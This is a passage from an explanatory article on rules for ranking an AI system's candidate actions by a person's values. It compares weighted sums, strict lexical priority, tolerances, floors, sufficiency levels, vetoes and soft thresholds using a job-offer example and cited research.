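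In ten test scenarios, ValuePlanner's plans had an average total of 17.08, against 11.91 for the best of four other methods. This is good evidence that it finds plans with high totals, but not that the totals are the right measure, since the system is instructed to maximise them. The researchers also had a language model infer the order of the agent's values from its behaviour alone. Average agreement with the real order was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and 0.75 to 0.81 for the other methods, so higher totals did not make the agent's priorities easier to infer.

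Two studies tested the scores. In the first, thirteen participants compared pairs of plans on each value and overall, and their judgements correlated strongly with the evaluator's scores. In the second, participants watched what the agent did in sixteen plans and guessed the order of its values. Their guesses were clearly more accurate than random orderings. The studies suggest that the evaluator's scores roughly match the gains people see, and that people can infer the agent's priorities from its actions. Neither study was designed to compare the sum with another rule. That would require pairs of plans that the two rules rank differently.

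### Do the weights matter?

The strongest evidence for weighted sums comes from research on prediction, where even crude weights often work well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, reviewed studies in which the weights came from intuition, a random draw, or counting every factor equally.

One of Dawes's examples concerns 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated after they had been in the program for some time. An equally weighted sum of their test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college had a correlation of 0.48 with these ratings. A sum with weights fitted by regression had a correlation of only 0.38 when Dawes tested it on students not used to fit the weights. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19, although that figure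 covers only 23 of the students.

Dawes reports similar results from other studies. In all five that he tabulates, equal weights predicted better than the average human judge. They also predicted new cases better than regression did in three of the four studies that compared the two. He concludes that people are good at choosing which factors to consider but bad at combining them.

Crude weights work because different sums of the same factors usually produce similar rankings. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have equal variance, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are reversed. Researchers call this a flat maximum because moving away from the best weights reduces accuracy only slightly.

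But Dawes warns that the result holds only if the factors are not negatively correlated. If the correlation between *X* and *Y* is −0.5, the correlation between the two sums falls to 0.5, and if it is −0.8, the two sums have no correlation at all. Factors are often negatively correlated in decisions between conflicting values. In the running example, the correlation between benevolence and achievement scores is almost exactly −1, so the weights can matter a lot. Raising the weight of benevolence from 0.40 to 0.43 is enough to replace A with D.

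Dawes's weights also serve a different purpose from those in a value profile. They are used to predict something, such as a student's later success, so any weights that predict well are good weights. The weights in a value profile are supposed to express what one person cares about, so setting them all equal would remove the information that makes the ranking personal.

Equal weights are easier to defend when a group cannot agree on its priorities. Dawes describes how the Denver police chose new ammunition in the 1970s. Policymakers disagreed about how to weigh a bullet's ability to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and of harm to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each criterion and weighted the criteria equally. The winning bullet stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and all sides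 accepted it. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet on both effectiveness and harm, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

For the job offer, this person puts benevolence first, but weighting all four values equally would rank the four actions in the same order. The person's value profile only reduced A's lead over C, from 0.10 with equal weights to 0.02.

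Whether weights count as equal also depends on the units. Dawes insists on standardising the factors first, which means dividing each one by how much it varies. Standardising the four values and weighting them equally puts D first and A second, because security scores vary the least, so each difference in them now counts for more.

A system that ranks actions could repeat the calculation with equal weights every time, with almost no effort. If the order stays the same, the system should not tell the user that their priorities produced it.

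## When should the more important value always win?

Under strict priority, a higher score on a less important value cannot make up for a lower score on a more important one. Declining the job and staying (B) has the highest benevolence score, so it ranks first for a person who puts benevolence first, however low it scores on self-direction or achievement.

### How the rule ranks actions

Under strict priority, the action that scores higher on the most important value ranks higher. If two actions tie on that value, their scores on the next most important value determine the order, and so on down the list. Actions that tie on every value share a place in the ranking.

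The names "lexical" and "lexicographic" come from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters match. In the running example, the benevolence scores are 0.8 for B, 0.7 for D, 0.2 for C and −0.6 for A. No two are equal, so the ranking is B, D, C, A, and the other twelve numbers in the score table have no effect.

*Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) explains how a program can find the top option without ranking the rest. The program finds every option that is best on the first objective, then the best of those on the second, and so on. This method assumes that no two objectives are equally important. Questionnaires often leave values tied, so a builder may have to put several values on one level and add up their scores, which brings back exchange rates between those values.

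The main drawback of strict priority is that the smallest gain on the top value outweighs any loss on the values below it. Suppose D scored a perfect 1 on self-direction, achievement and security, and B scored −1 on all three. The weighted sum would favour D by 0.88 to −0.28, but strict priority would still put B first because it scores 0.1 higher on benevolence.

Lower-ranked values also matter less as scores become more finely graded, because ties become rarer. The table shows how often two actions would tie on the top value, or on the top two, if scores were independent and all equally likely.

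| Scale from −1 to 1 | Possible scores | Second value consulted | Third value consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels | 5 | 20% | 4% |
| Steps of 0.1 | 21 | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Steps of 0.01 | 201 | 0.5% | 0.002% |

With more detailed labels, one value therefore determines almost the whole ranking. Much of the extra detail may also be noise. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.15, as assumed earlier, the rule puts B above D only 68% of the time.

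### Can weights imitate strict priority?

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that when scores on each value are continuous, no formula that gives each action a single real number can reproduce strict priority. Therefore no weighted sum can do so, however extreme its weights.

The proof needs only two values, such as benevolence and self-direction. Suppose such a formula exists. For each benevolence score, imagine one action with the worst possible self-direction score and another with the best. The second ranks higher, so the formula gives it a larger number, which leaves a gap between the two. The gaps for different benevolence scores can't overlap, because even the worse action at a higher benevolence score ranks above the better action at a lower one.

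Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each benevolence score would have a fraction of its own. But a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so the formula can't exist. Number systems that include infinitely small quantities avoid the problem. Rizza describes utility functions that use such numbers for the strict-priority order on a plane.

Debreu's result doesn't affect scores with a fixed number of decimal places. If scores run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a weighted sum reproduces strict priority exactly when each value has 21 times the weight of the next. If *w* is the weight of the top value, the smallest gain on it is worth 0.1*w*. The largest possible loss on any other value is 2, from 1 to −1, so the largest loss on all of them together is worth

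2*w* × (1/21 + 1/21² + 1/21³ + …)

This stays below 2*w*/20 = 0.1*w* for any number of values. For four values, the weights could be 9,261, 441, 21 and 1. The totals in the running example are then 7,134.3 for B, 6,388.6 for D, 1,988.8 for C and −5,094.8 for A, which is the strict-priority order.

With steps of 0.01, each weight would have to be 201 times the next, and this factor grows without limit as the steps shrink. Even with steps of 0.1, the top weight for nineteen values would be about 6 × 10²³ times the bottom one. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about sixteen digits, so the least important values would be lost to rounding, which makes it safer to compare the values one at a time.

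The steep weights used for strict priority make a gain of 0.1 on benevolence worth a loss of 2.1 on self-direction, which is more than the whole length of the scale. A system could ask the person whether they would accept the worst possible outcome for their independence in exchange for very slightly better care for their parent. Someone who says no doesn't have a strict priority, even if they sincerely put family first.

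Far less extreme weights can give the same ranking for a particular set of actions. If the other three weights stay in the same proportions to one another, giving benevolence just over 0.70 of the total weight is enough to rank these four actions B, D, C, A.

### Adding a tolerance

A tolerance lets the rule ignore small differences in score. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), the rule takes each value in turn, keeps every remaining action that scores within the tolerance of the best one, and then compares those actions on the next value.

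With a tolerance of 0.1, only B and D remain after the actions are compared on benevolence, and D then ranks first on self-direction. By choosing D over B, the person gives up a little benevolence but loses much less self-direction.

In standard computer arithmetic, 0.8 − 0.1 comes out slightly more than 0.7, so a program that compared the scores directly would wrongly exclude D and choose B. Storing the scores as whole numbers of tenths (8 for 0.8) prevents the error.

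The result also depends on the size of the tolerance. D wins for any tolerance from 0.1 up to, but not including, 0.4. At 0.4, B and D tie on all four values, so the rule ranks neither above the other.

### Why a tolerance can produce cycles

Suppose there are three ways of looking after the parent, which differ only on benevolence and self-direction. The person puts benevolence first and compares the options in pairs. A difference of up to 0.1 on benevolence counts as a tie, but any difference on self-direction matters.

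| Option | Benevolence | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Visit on weekdays | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Visit every day | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Move in | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Weekday visits beat daily visits, because the two tie on benevolence and weekday visits are better for self-direction. Daily visits beat moving in for the same reason. But moving in beats weekday visits, because it scores 0.2 higher on benevolence, which is too large a difference to count as a tie. Each option loses to another, so there is no best one.

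The psychologist Amos Tversky analysed this kind of rule, called a lexicographic semiorder, in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In his example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so when two candidates' IQ scores differ by three points or less, the employer chooses the more experienced one. Tversky considered the rule especially appealing when the scores are noisy, as machine-made labels are.

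Tversky also looked for such cycles in people's choices. He offered students five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Eight students, selected from eighteen because they seemed likely to show the pattern, chose repeatedly between pairs of these gambles. Six of them had cyclic preferences, and for five the result was statistically significant. They tended to take the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when the chances differed more. One student described almost exactly this rule but didn't think it could lead to a cycle.

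*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examines Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and argues that there is still no clear evidence of cyclic preferences. Even if people's preferences are not cyclic, a program that compares actions in pairs with a tolerance can produce a cycle.

### Ways to avoid cycles

Skalse and colleagues' method avoids cycles because it compares every action with the best one remaining. Among the three care options, the highest benevolence score is 0.8, so the method eliminates weekday visits, which score 0.6. It then picks daily visits because they score highest on self-direction, where any difference is enough to decide.

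However, the result can now depend on options that can't win. If moving in becomes impossible, the highest benevolence score falls to 0.7, so weekday visits stay in consideration and beat daily visits. This breaks Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the person's choice between two kinds of visit depends on a third option they would not have taken.

Fixed score bands avoid both problems. The builder divides the scale into bands before seeing the actions and treats all scores in a band as equal. The rule is then strict priority on coarser scores, so it can't produce a cycle, and adding an option doesn't change how two others compare. Skalse and colleagues mention a similar method that stores the scores at low precision, so that rounding serves as the tolerance.

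The drawback of bands is that the ranking can depend on where their boundaries fall. Suppose each band is 0.2 wide and one begins at 0.8. B's benevolence score of 0.8 is then in a higher band than D's 0.7, so B ranks above D. If the boundaries move down by 0.1, both scores fall in the band from 0.7 up to 0.9, and D ranks higher because of its self-direction score, even though nothing about the person or the actions has changed. Bands can also separate 0.79 from 0.80 while treating 0.60 and 0.79 as equal.

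A builder could instead treat any chain of near-ties as one tie. All three care options would then tie on benevolence, and weekday visits would win. But with enough options spaced 0.1 apart, a chain could stretch from −1 to 1, and abandoning the parent would tie on benevolence with caring for them perfectly.

For a single decision with a few options, measuring from the best option is probably the least harmful method, if the system checks whether removing a losing option changes the winner. Fixed bands are better for a long list that changes often, such as a feed, because consistency matters more there than where any one boundary falls.

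### The philosophical case for priority

Philosophers have defended strict priorities mainly for cases in which it seems unacceptable to let a gain in one value make up for a loss in another. In John Rawls's theory of justice, personal liberties have lexical priority over wealth. The philosopher Michael Huemer explains on his blog, Fake Nous, that this means no increase in wealth can justify infringing them. But Rawls was setting priorities for a just state, so his theory doesn't show that one person's goals should work the same way.

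A related argument concerns goods that no amount of a lesser good can match. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two versions, following the philosopher James Griffin:

- **Strong superiority:** any amount of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower one. Griffin calls this "trumping".
- **Weak superiority:** enough of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower one. Griffin calls this "discontinuity".

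Arrhenius and Rabinowicz extend the distinction to attributes, so it can be applied to a score table. For example, benevolence is strongly superior to achievement if every improvement in benevolence is better than any change in achievement. Strict priority requires strong superiority. Weak superiority requires only that some improvement in benevolence be better than any change in achievement.

Many of the persuasive examples support only the weak version. Griffin suggests that fifty years of life at a very high level, with good relationships, an appreciation of beauty and the chance to accomplish something, outranks any number of years barely worth living. His example doesn't show whether a single minute at the high level would also outrank any number of those years.

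A weighted sum can satisfy weak superiority because the action scores have an upper limit. With the original weights, raising benevolence from 0 to 1 adds 0.4 to an action's total, while raising achievement from 0 to 1 adds 0.2. Any benevolence gain above 0.5 therefore outweighs the largest possible achievement gain from 0. Someone who feels that enough care for their family matters more than any success at work may need a high weight for benevolence rather than a strict priority.

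### The continuity objection

The main objection to superiority is that small steps can connect a higher good to a lower one. For example, one might help a parent, an aunt, a neighbour, an acquaintance or a stranger, each slightly less close than the last. Benevolence covers only people one is close to, so somewhere in this series a slight difference in closeness moves the act from benevolence to universalism. If benevolence has strict priority, that difference turns a reason that outweighs everything into one that seldom counts.

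Graded scores help a little, because the benevolence score can fall gradually from the parent to the stranger. But under strict priority, even a benevolence score of 0.01 outranks the greatest possible gain on universalism. Strict priority is therefore hardest to defend between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, where he calls the dividing lines arbitrary.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a general version of the problem. One good is weakly superior to another if enough of the first is better than any amount of the second. If the ranking is complete and transitive, and the first good in a finite series is weakly superior to the last, then at least one good in the series must be weakly superior to the next, however small the steps are. Yet it seems odd that enough of one good could be better than any amount of another that is only slightly worse.

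The authors describe two responses. We could give up superiority and conclude that a series of small losses never leads to something radically worse. They find this more plausible for pleasures that differ slightly in intensity. Or we could accept superiority but deny that it requires a vast difference in value, which may suit a broader list of goods that includes achievements.

They support the second response with a numerical example. Three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further unit of the same good adds half as much as the unit before. The first good is strongly superior to the third, because one unit of the first is worth 5 and no amount of the third can reach a total of 4. But strong superiority does not hold between neighbouring goods, because three units of the second are worth 5.25, more than one unit of the first, and three units of the third are worth 3.5, more than one unit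 of the second.

The example depends on diminishing returns. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that if replacing part of a whole with something better always improved the whole, strong superiority would have to appear at some single step. Their response also allows superiority with ordinary finite values. It supports large weights and diminishing returns better than it supports strict priority, which lets even the smallest unit of the higher value decide.

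### Small risks to the top value

Risk is another difficulty for giving one value strict priority. Philosophers often discuss the claim that one should cause any number of mild headaches rather than one death. Driving to a pharmacy for painkillers carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident, so a rule that gives life strict priority and counts every risk would forbid the drive, no matter how many headaches the painkillers would cure.

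The philosopher Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) that treating a death as infinitely bad makes matters worse. Suppose a doctor has three drugs that cure a fatal disease, with a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. Multiplying any of these chances by infinity gives infinity, so the calculation rates all three drugs as equally bad. Scoring risk to life separately and comparing it first ranks the safest drug first, but this method still forbids the trip to the pharmacy.

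Huemer argues that every way of applying strict priority to risk fails. If it applies to any risk at all, it forbids nearly everything, and if it applies only to certain harm, it almost never applies. If it applies only above a threshold of risk, it gives inconsistent results. For example, suppose courts may punish people whose chance of being innocent is at most 5%. They may then punish two defendants who each have a 4% chance of being innocent. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 7.84%, so punishing both would be forbidden if it counted as a single action.

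Smith replies that a workable theory can ignore some risks. He builds on Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), which introduced this approach and also defends priorities. To keep the theory stable, Smith proposes judging which risks are negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by its probability alone. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that standard expected utility theory can already accommodate absolute priorities.

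In a ranking of actions, a tolerance has much the same effect as ignoring negligible risks. If driving to the pharmacy lowers the safety score by 0.0001, a tolerance of 0.1 treats it as equal to staying at home on safety. Huemer's objection to thresholds still applies, because small losses add up. Ten decisions that each lose 0.1 on benevolence lose a full point in total, even though the rule ignores each loss. A system used repeatedly would need to track these losses.

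### Machines that learn under strict priorities

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Skalse and colleagues adapted it to handle several rewards ranked by priority. Their agents maximise the first reward, then the second as far as they can without reducing the first, and so on.

In one family of their algorithms, the agent separately estimates how much of each reward it will collect after each possible action. It usually chooses by the tolerance method described above, but sometimes tries a random action to learn. The tolerance is useful because learned estimates for two equally good actions rarely match exactly. Without it, estimation errors on the first reward could prevent the second from having any influence.

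The researchers prove that these agents eventually learn the strict-priority solution under certain conditions. One is that the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. They call this a strong condition because people usually don't know this gap in advance. Taken literally, the condition excludes exact ties, the only cases in which a lower-priority reward matters, so it presumably covers only actions with unequal values.

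For larger tolerances, they prove a limit on the loss. The total shortfall on the first reward is eventually at most

tolerance ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A tolerance of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 1 when γ is 0.9 and up to 10 when γ is 0.99, because small concessions can add up to more when the future counts more. The same limit applies to the second reward, but the result doesn't cover the third or later ones.

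The experiments gave safety priority over performance and had mixed results. In a task where agents balanced a pole on a moving cart, one strict-priority agent stayed quite safe and earned about as much reward as agents that ignored safety. In a grid with dangerous squares, the same type of agent was the safest but earned no reward, while two others were about as safe as most competitors and earned the most. When driving through a busy intersection, all the agents crashed about as often as one acting at random, but the strict-priority agents still learned to earn more reward for reaching their destination.

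Skalse and colleagues regard the intersection result as a graceful failure, since the agents improved on the second objective when the first was too hard. But the result also shows that putting safety first doesn't guarantee an acceptable level of it. The builder could set a floor at an acceptable level, but would need to know what level is achievable.

*LPPG-RL* (2025) extends this work with another algorithm for learning under strict priorities, and argues that standard methods for several objectives are inefficient for this purpose. Many of them first approximate the full set of policies that no other policy beats on every objective, then search that set for the one that fits the priorities.

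*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies a small tolerance to route planning under uncertainty. Its first objective can be the worst single cost on the route instead of the total. For personal values, this would mean first avoiding a plan's most severe violation, even if many small benefits could offset it in a total.

Some systems follow strict priorities only loosely. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a language model to generate scientific ideas, checks each idea against five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, the reward counts only the primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, the reward counts all the criteria it meets. An idea that meets every primary criterion earns 5 points, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7. The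 formula is meant to help early in training, but it can give a higher reward to an idea that is worse by the system's own priorities.

Strict priority works more naturally when the top objective is to avoid breaking specific rules. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), an agent first minimises its expected number of norm violations and considers its ordinary reward last. Each violation scores −1, and avoiding one scores 0. When consequences are predictable, many actions tie at zero violations, and the lower objectives can decide among them. Similarly, a person might give strict priority to not lying to their parent, which rules out few actions, and still weigh how much help to give against other things they care about.

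## What can a threshold do that weights cannot?

A person may be willing to let a parent down slightly, but not badly, for the sake of a good job. A weighted sum can't represent this, because it applies the same weight along the whole scale. With a weight of 0.4, losing 0.1 on benevolence lowers the total by 0.04 points whether the score falls from 0 to −0.1 or from −0.9 to −1. A weight high enough to rule out serious harm would also rule out slight harm that the person accepts.

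A threshold is a level at which the treatment of a score changes. Ranking rules use thresholds in three ways:

| Use | Rule |
|---|---|
| Floor *f*ᵥ | Exclude action *a* if *s*(*a*, *v*) < *f*ᵥ on any value *v* |
| Sufficiency level *t*ᵥ | Replace *s*(*a*, *v*) with *t*ᵥ wherever it is higher than *t*ᵥ, then rank |
| Veto threshold *d*ᵥ | Don't count *a* as at least as good as *b* if *s*(*b*, *v*) − *s*(*a*, *v*) > *d*ᵥ on any value *v* |

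### Floors

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option, and often look for one that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, might consider only prices above $15,000 satisfactory. When a choice involves several aims without a common unit, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige, an outcome is satisfactory only if it reaches a minimum, or aspiration level, on every aim. Economists now call this approach satisficing.

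Simon's rule doesn't rank the satisfactory options. A person who examines them one at a time simply takes the first. A system that already has a full score table can instead apply the floors and then rank what is left by weighted sum. In the running example, the result depends on the floor as follows:

| Floor on every value | Excluded | First choice |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | None | A: take the job now |
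| −0.5 | A and B | C: ask for a later start, ahead of D |
| −0.2 | A, B and D | C, the only action left |
| 0.2 | All four | None |

C comes first at any common floor above −0.6 and up to 0.1, so the person doesn't need to set the level precisely. D can't come first under any common floor, because C has both a higher total and a better worst score. Setting a separate floor for each value can put D first. If benevolence must reach 0.5 and the other values only −0.7, B and D remain, and D has the higher total.

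Floors can also select compromises that no weights would. When the employer offered a delay of only a week, asking for a later start scored 0.1 on both benevolence and achievement, and no choice of weights ranked it first. A floor of −0.4 on both values excludes both taking the job and staying, so asking for a later start ranks first. *gTLO* (2022) gives the ability to select such compromises as a reason for using thresholds when training agents on several objectives.

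### Sufficiency levels

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate a sufficiency level with the story of Leibniz's ass. A hungry ass stands between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, somebody may steal the other, so it stays where it is and starves. Gábor and colleagues cap the food score at the amount the ass needs to survive. All plans that provide at least this much then tie on food, and the plan with the fewest thefts ranks first.

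A sufficiency level therefore creates the ties that strict priority needs before it can consult a less important value. Suppose the person in the running example puts benevolence first and self-direction second, and sets a sufficiency level only for benevolence. Any of the four actions can then come first:

| Benevolence is sufficient at | First choice |
|---|---|
| −0.6 or lower | A: take the job now |
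| Above −0.6, up to 0.2 | C: ask for a later start |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.7 | D: decline, ask again next year |
| Above 0.7 | B: decline and stay |

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast sufficiency levels with tolerances. A traveller with a sufficiency level wants to arrive within 30 minutes, while one with a tolerance wants to take at most 20% longer than the fastest possible trip. A fixed level has the advantage that each action's adjusted score depends on that action alone, so the rule can't produce cycles, and removing a losing option can't change the winner. If 0.6 is enough benevolence, the three ways of caring for the parent in the previous section tie on benevolence, and weekday visits win whether or not moving in is possible.

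Sufficiency levels can also limit how much high scores offset low ones in a weighted sum. If every score above 0.5 counts as 0.5, the totals become 0.22 for C, 0.12 for D, −0.01 for A and −0.03 for B. A's perfect scores on self-direction and achievement no longer make up for the harm to the parent.

However, improvements beyond a sufficiency level count for nothing. Simon considers this objection for the house seller, who would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. He replies that the seller may have to answer each offer before seeing the next, or that the extra money may matter so little that ignoring it is a fair approximation. The first reply doesn't help when all the options are available at once, as they are for the job offer. The second is plausible for some values, such as security, but a person may well still care about giving a parent more help after the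 sufficiency level is met.

### Vetoes

Bernard Roy's *The outranking approach and the foundations of electre methods* (1991) sets out the ideas behind ELECTRE, a family of methods that compare actions in pairs. In the basic version, *a* counts as at least as good as *b* if the values on which *a* does at least as well have enough of the total weight, and *b* does not beat *a* by more than the veto threshold on any value.

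Suppose an action needs half the weight to count as at least as good as another, and the person sets a veto threshold of 0.75 on benevolence alone. Each pair of actions in the running example splits the weight equally, so every action meets the weight requirement against every other. But B, D and C beat A on benevolence by 1.4, 1.3 and 0.8, which all exceed the veto threshold. A therefore doesn't count as at least as good as any of them. All three still count as at least as good as A, so A comes last and the others tie.

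Unlike a floor, a veto depends on the alternatives. If every other action scored 0 on benevolence, A would not be vetoed for scoring −0.6. But the veto would stop an action that scored 0 from counting as at least as good as B, which scores 0.8, even though the action scoring 0 harms nobody. A veto suits a person who won't neglect their parent when they could do much better. If they won't treat their parent that badly whatever the alternatives, a floor is more suitable.

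Vetoes can also leave two actions unranked relative to each other. With a threshold of 1 on every value, the veto on benevolence prevents A from counting as at least as good as B, and the veto on self-direction prevents B from counting as at least as good as A. As Bouyssou notes, relations built this way are generally neither complete nor transitive, so a single ranking requires a further step.

### Where should the levels come from?

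A value profile contains no minimum levels, so a system has to get them another way. The simplest way is to ask the person what outcome would rule an option out, such as leaving the parent with nobody to call on. The model that labels the actions should then score the described outcome too, so that the minimum and the action scores are on the same scale.

The person may find it easier to judge examples than to name a limit. Dias and Mousseau (2006) study how to infer veto settings in ELECTRE, and a system could estimate floors in a similar way. If the person rejects A as unacceptable but would consider D, a common floor must lie above −0.6 and no higher than −0.3.

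For some values, the threshold could depend on what the person can expect from other options. Simon shows that a house seller who knows the chances of future offers should set today's acceptance price at the amount they expect to get by waiting. A job seeker with good prospects could likewise set a higher threshold for achievement than one with few.

A value's importance to a person is different from the minimum level of it they will accept. A person with comfortable savings may put security last and still refuse any option that could leave them homeless. Their low weight for security reflects how little they want more of it and doesn't measure how much they could bear to lose. Giving important values higher floors would also favour them twice, because the weights already favour them when the system ranks the remaining actions. Unless the person says otherwise, low floors that exclude only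 actions that severely harm a value are a safer default than floors in proportion to the weights.

Builders should also set floors on only a few values when the list is long. If an action has a 95% chance of passing each floor, independently of the others, it has an 81% chance of passing all of four floors but only a 38% chance of passing all of nineteen.

### What if no action passes?

With a floor of 0.2 on every value, even C fails, because it scores only 0.1 on security. A system can respond by relaxing the floors, starting with the least important value. Without the floor on security, C passes the other three and wins. Tercan and Prabhu describe the same procedure in reverse, starting with the most important requirement and adding the next until no solution satisfies them all. Lowering a floor is safer than removing it, because removing it would also admit an action that scored −1 on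 security.

Another method is to choose the action with the smallest worst shortfall. C misses the floor of 0.2 by at most 0.1, compared with 0.5 for D and 0.8 for both A and B, so this method also selects C. If the floor is 0.5, the two methods select different actions. Only B and D provide enough benevolence, and neither provides enough self-direction, so relaxing the other floors leaves B and D, and D has the higher weighted sum. Minimising the worst shortfall still selects C, which never falls short by more than 0.4, while D falls short by 0.8 on achievement. Relaxing the floors in order follows the person's priorities, while minimising the worst shortfall limits how far the action falls short on any one value. The second method assumes that scores on different values are comparable.

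The system can also tell the person that no option passes and ask them to reconsider. Simon expects people who have trouble finding a satisfactory option to lower their aspiration levels or search for new options. He gave students and friends a problem in which one choice promised either a large profit or ruin, and found that they tried to invent safer alternatives. Looking for a new option is often the best response when none passes. If the person had thought only of taking the job or staying, both would fail a floor of −0.5, and they should then look for ideas like asking for a later start. The floor may mark a limit the person meant to keep, so the system shouldn't lower it without telling them.

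Doing nothing is rarely neutral, since ignoring the job offer amounts to declining it. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, warn that an agent with many objectives may be unable to act because every action harms at least one of them. They propose that the agent ask a human for help when its rule vetoes the action ranked highest by a plain sum and it has no other usable plan.

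### Jumps, label errors and risks

A hard floor creates a jump at the boundary. With a floor of −0.5, an action that scores −0.49 on benevolence stays in the ranking and may win, while an otherwise identical action at −0.51 is excluded. In a weighted sum, their scores would differ by only 0.008.

The jump makes label errors more serious. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier calculation, A would wrongly pass the floor of −0.5 about 25% of the time, and would then usually come first. D would wrongly fail about 11% of the time. An error on an unimportant value has little effect on a weighted sum, but if that value has a floor, the same error can exclude the best action. A system can reduce the problem by asking the person about any score close to a floor.

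A single score can also hide a small chance of serious harm. Suppose the parent would probably cope if the person left, which scores 0 on benevolence, but has a 10% chance of a relapse while alone, which scores −1. The average is −0.1, which passes a floor of −0.5. Rădulescu and Mannion distinguish between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of the possible outcomes. The two methods give the same answer for a weighted sum but can differ for a threshold.

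Applying the floor to every possible outcome, as Simon's rule does, would exclude almost every action, because almost any could go badly wrong. Limiting the probability of a violation is more practical, although Huemer's objection that small risks add up applies too.

### Soft thresholds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas replace the hard threshold with a curve that penalises violations more and more steeply. They give three reasons. The right threshold may be impossible to know in advance, a gradual change of priority may fit people's aims better than a sudden one, and it may be closer to how people handle competing needs. Their main formula, SFELLA, converts each score *x* as follows:

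- ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is positive
- 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise

A score of 1 becomes 0.69, but a score of −1 becomes −1.72. Smith and colleagues add the converted scores without weights. Multiplying them by the person's weights first gives these totals for the running example:

| Action | Weighted sum | Weighted sum after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| C: ask for a later start | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| D: decline, ask again next year | 0.20 | 0.11 |
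| A: take the job now | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| B: decline and stay | 0.10 | −0.09 |

C wins without a floor. The earlier imaginary action with the worst possible benevolence score and perfect scores on everything else falls from 0.20 to −0.27, below all four. The jump also disappears, since the actions at −0.49 and −0.51 now differ by only 0.013. Risk also has a more gradual effect under the curve. Averaging the converted scores for the possible relapse gives −0.17, whereas converting the average gives −0.11, so averaging after conversion gives more weight to the rare disaster.

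But the curve requires choosing a scale for the scores. Dividing every score by 20 before converting it makes the curve almost straight over the range in use, and A comes first again. The result also depends on where zero is set, because the steep penalties begin there.

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a thresholded rule in four simple grid worlds, where agents had to complete a task without causing side effects such as broken bottles. The thresholded agent had to reach a set level of safety before its progress on the task counted. The table shows average performance, including penalties for damage.

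| Task | SFELLA, while learning | Threshold, while learning | SFELLA, afterwards | Threshold, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Moving a box | −10.3 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

The soft rule learned faster in three tasks, probably because the thresholded agent sometimes stalled when every way of finishing seemed too risky. In the fourth task, the soft rule did far worse, even after learning. It caught up with the threshold when the researchers made the safety signal ten times as strong or the task reward a hundred times weaker. They had expected the soft rule to be less affected by such changes of scale, but the evidence was mixed. The threshold was already well tuned to these tasks, so the comparison suggests that both rules need tuning, but it doesn't show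 which one fits a person's values.

A sufficiency level can also be soft. An older formula, MORE, has an upper limit, so further gains eventually count for almost nothing. SFELLA has no upper limit. In another experiment, agents had to maintain their food and water supplies and could also collect gold. When gold was most valuable, agents using MORE spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, compared with 258 for agents using SFELLA. MORE is therefore closer to a sufficiency level, while SFELLA suits a person who always wants somewhat more.

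A curve of this kind doesn't forbid any action outright, so it can't represent a person who refuses on principle to trade off a value at all. For that person, a system can rule out any action that scores below the limit they name and use a curve for the scores above it.

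## Are there alternatives to sums, strict priorities and thresholds?

Some recent systems choose an action from a person's values by comparing actions in pairs, ignoring all but a few values, leaving the trade-off to a language model, or looking for the action closest to a target. When applied to the running example, some of these methods turn out to be closer to a weighted sum than they first appear, and others have side effects their designers do not discuss.

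### How ValuePilot ranks actions

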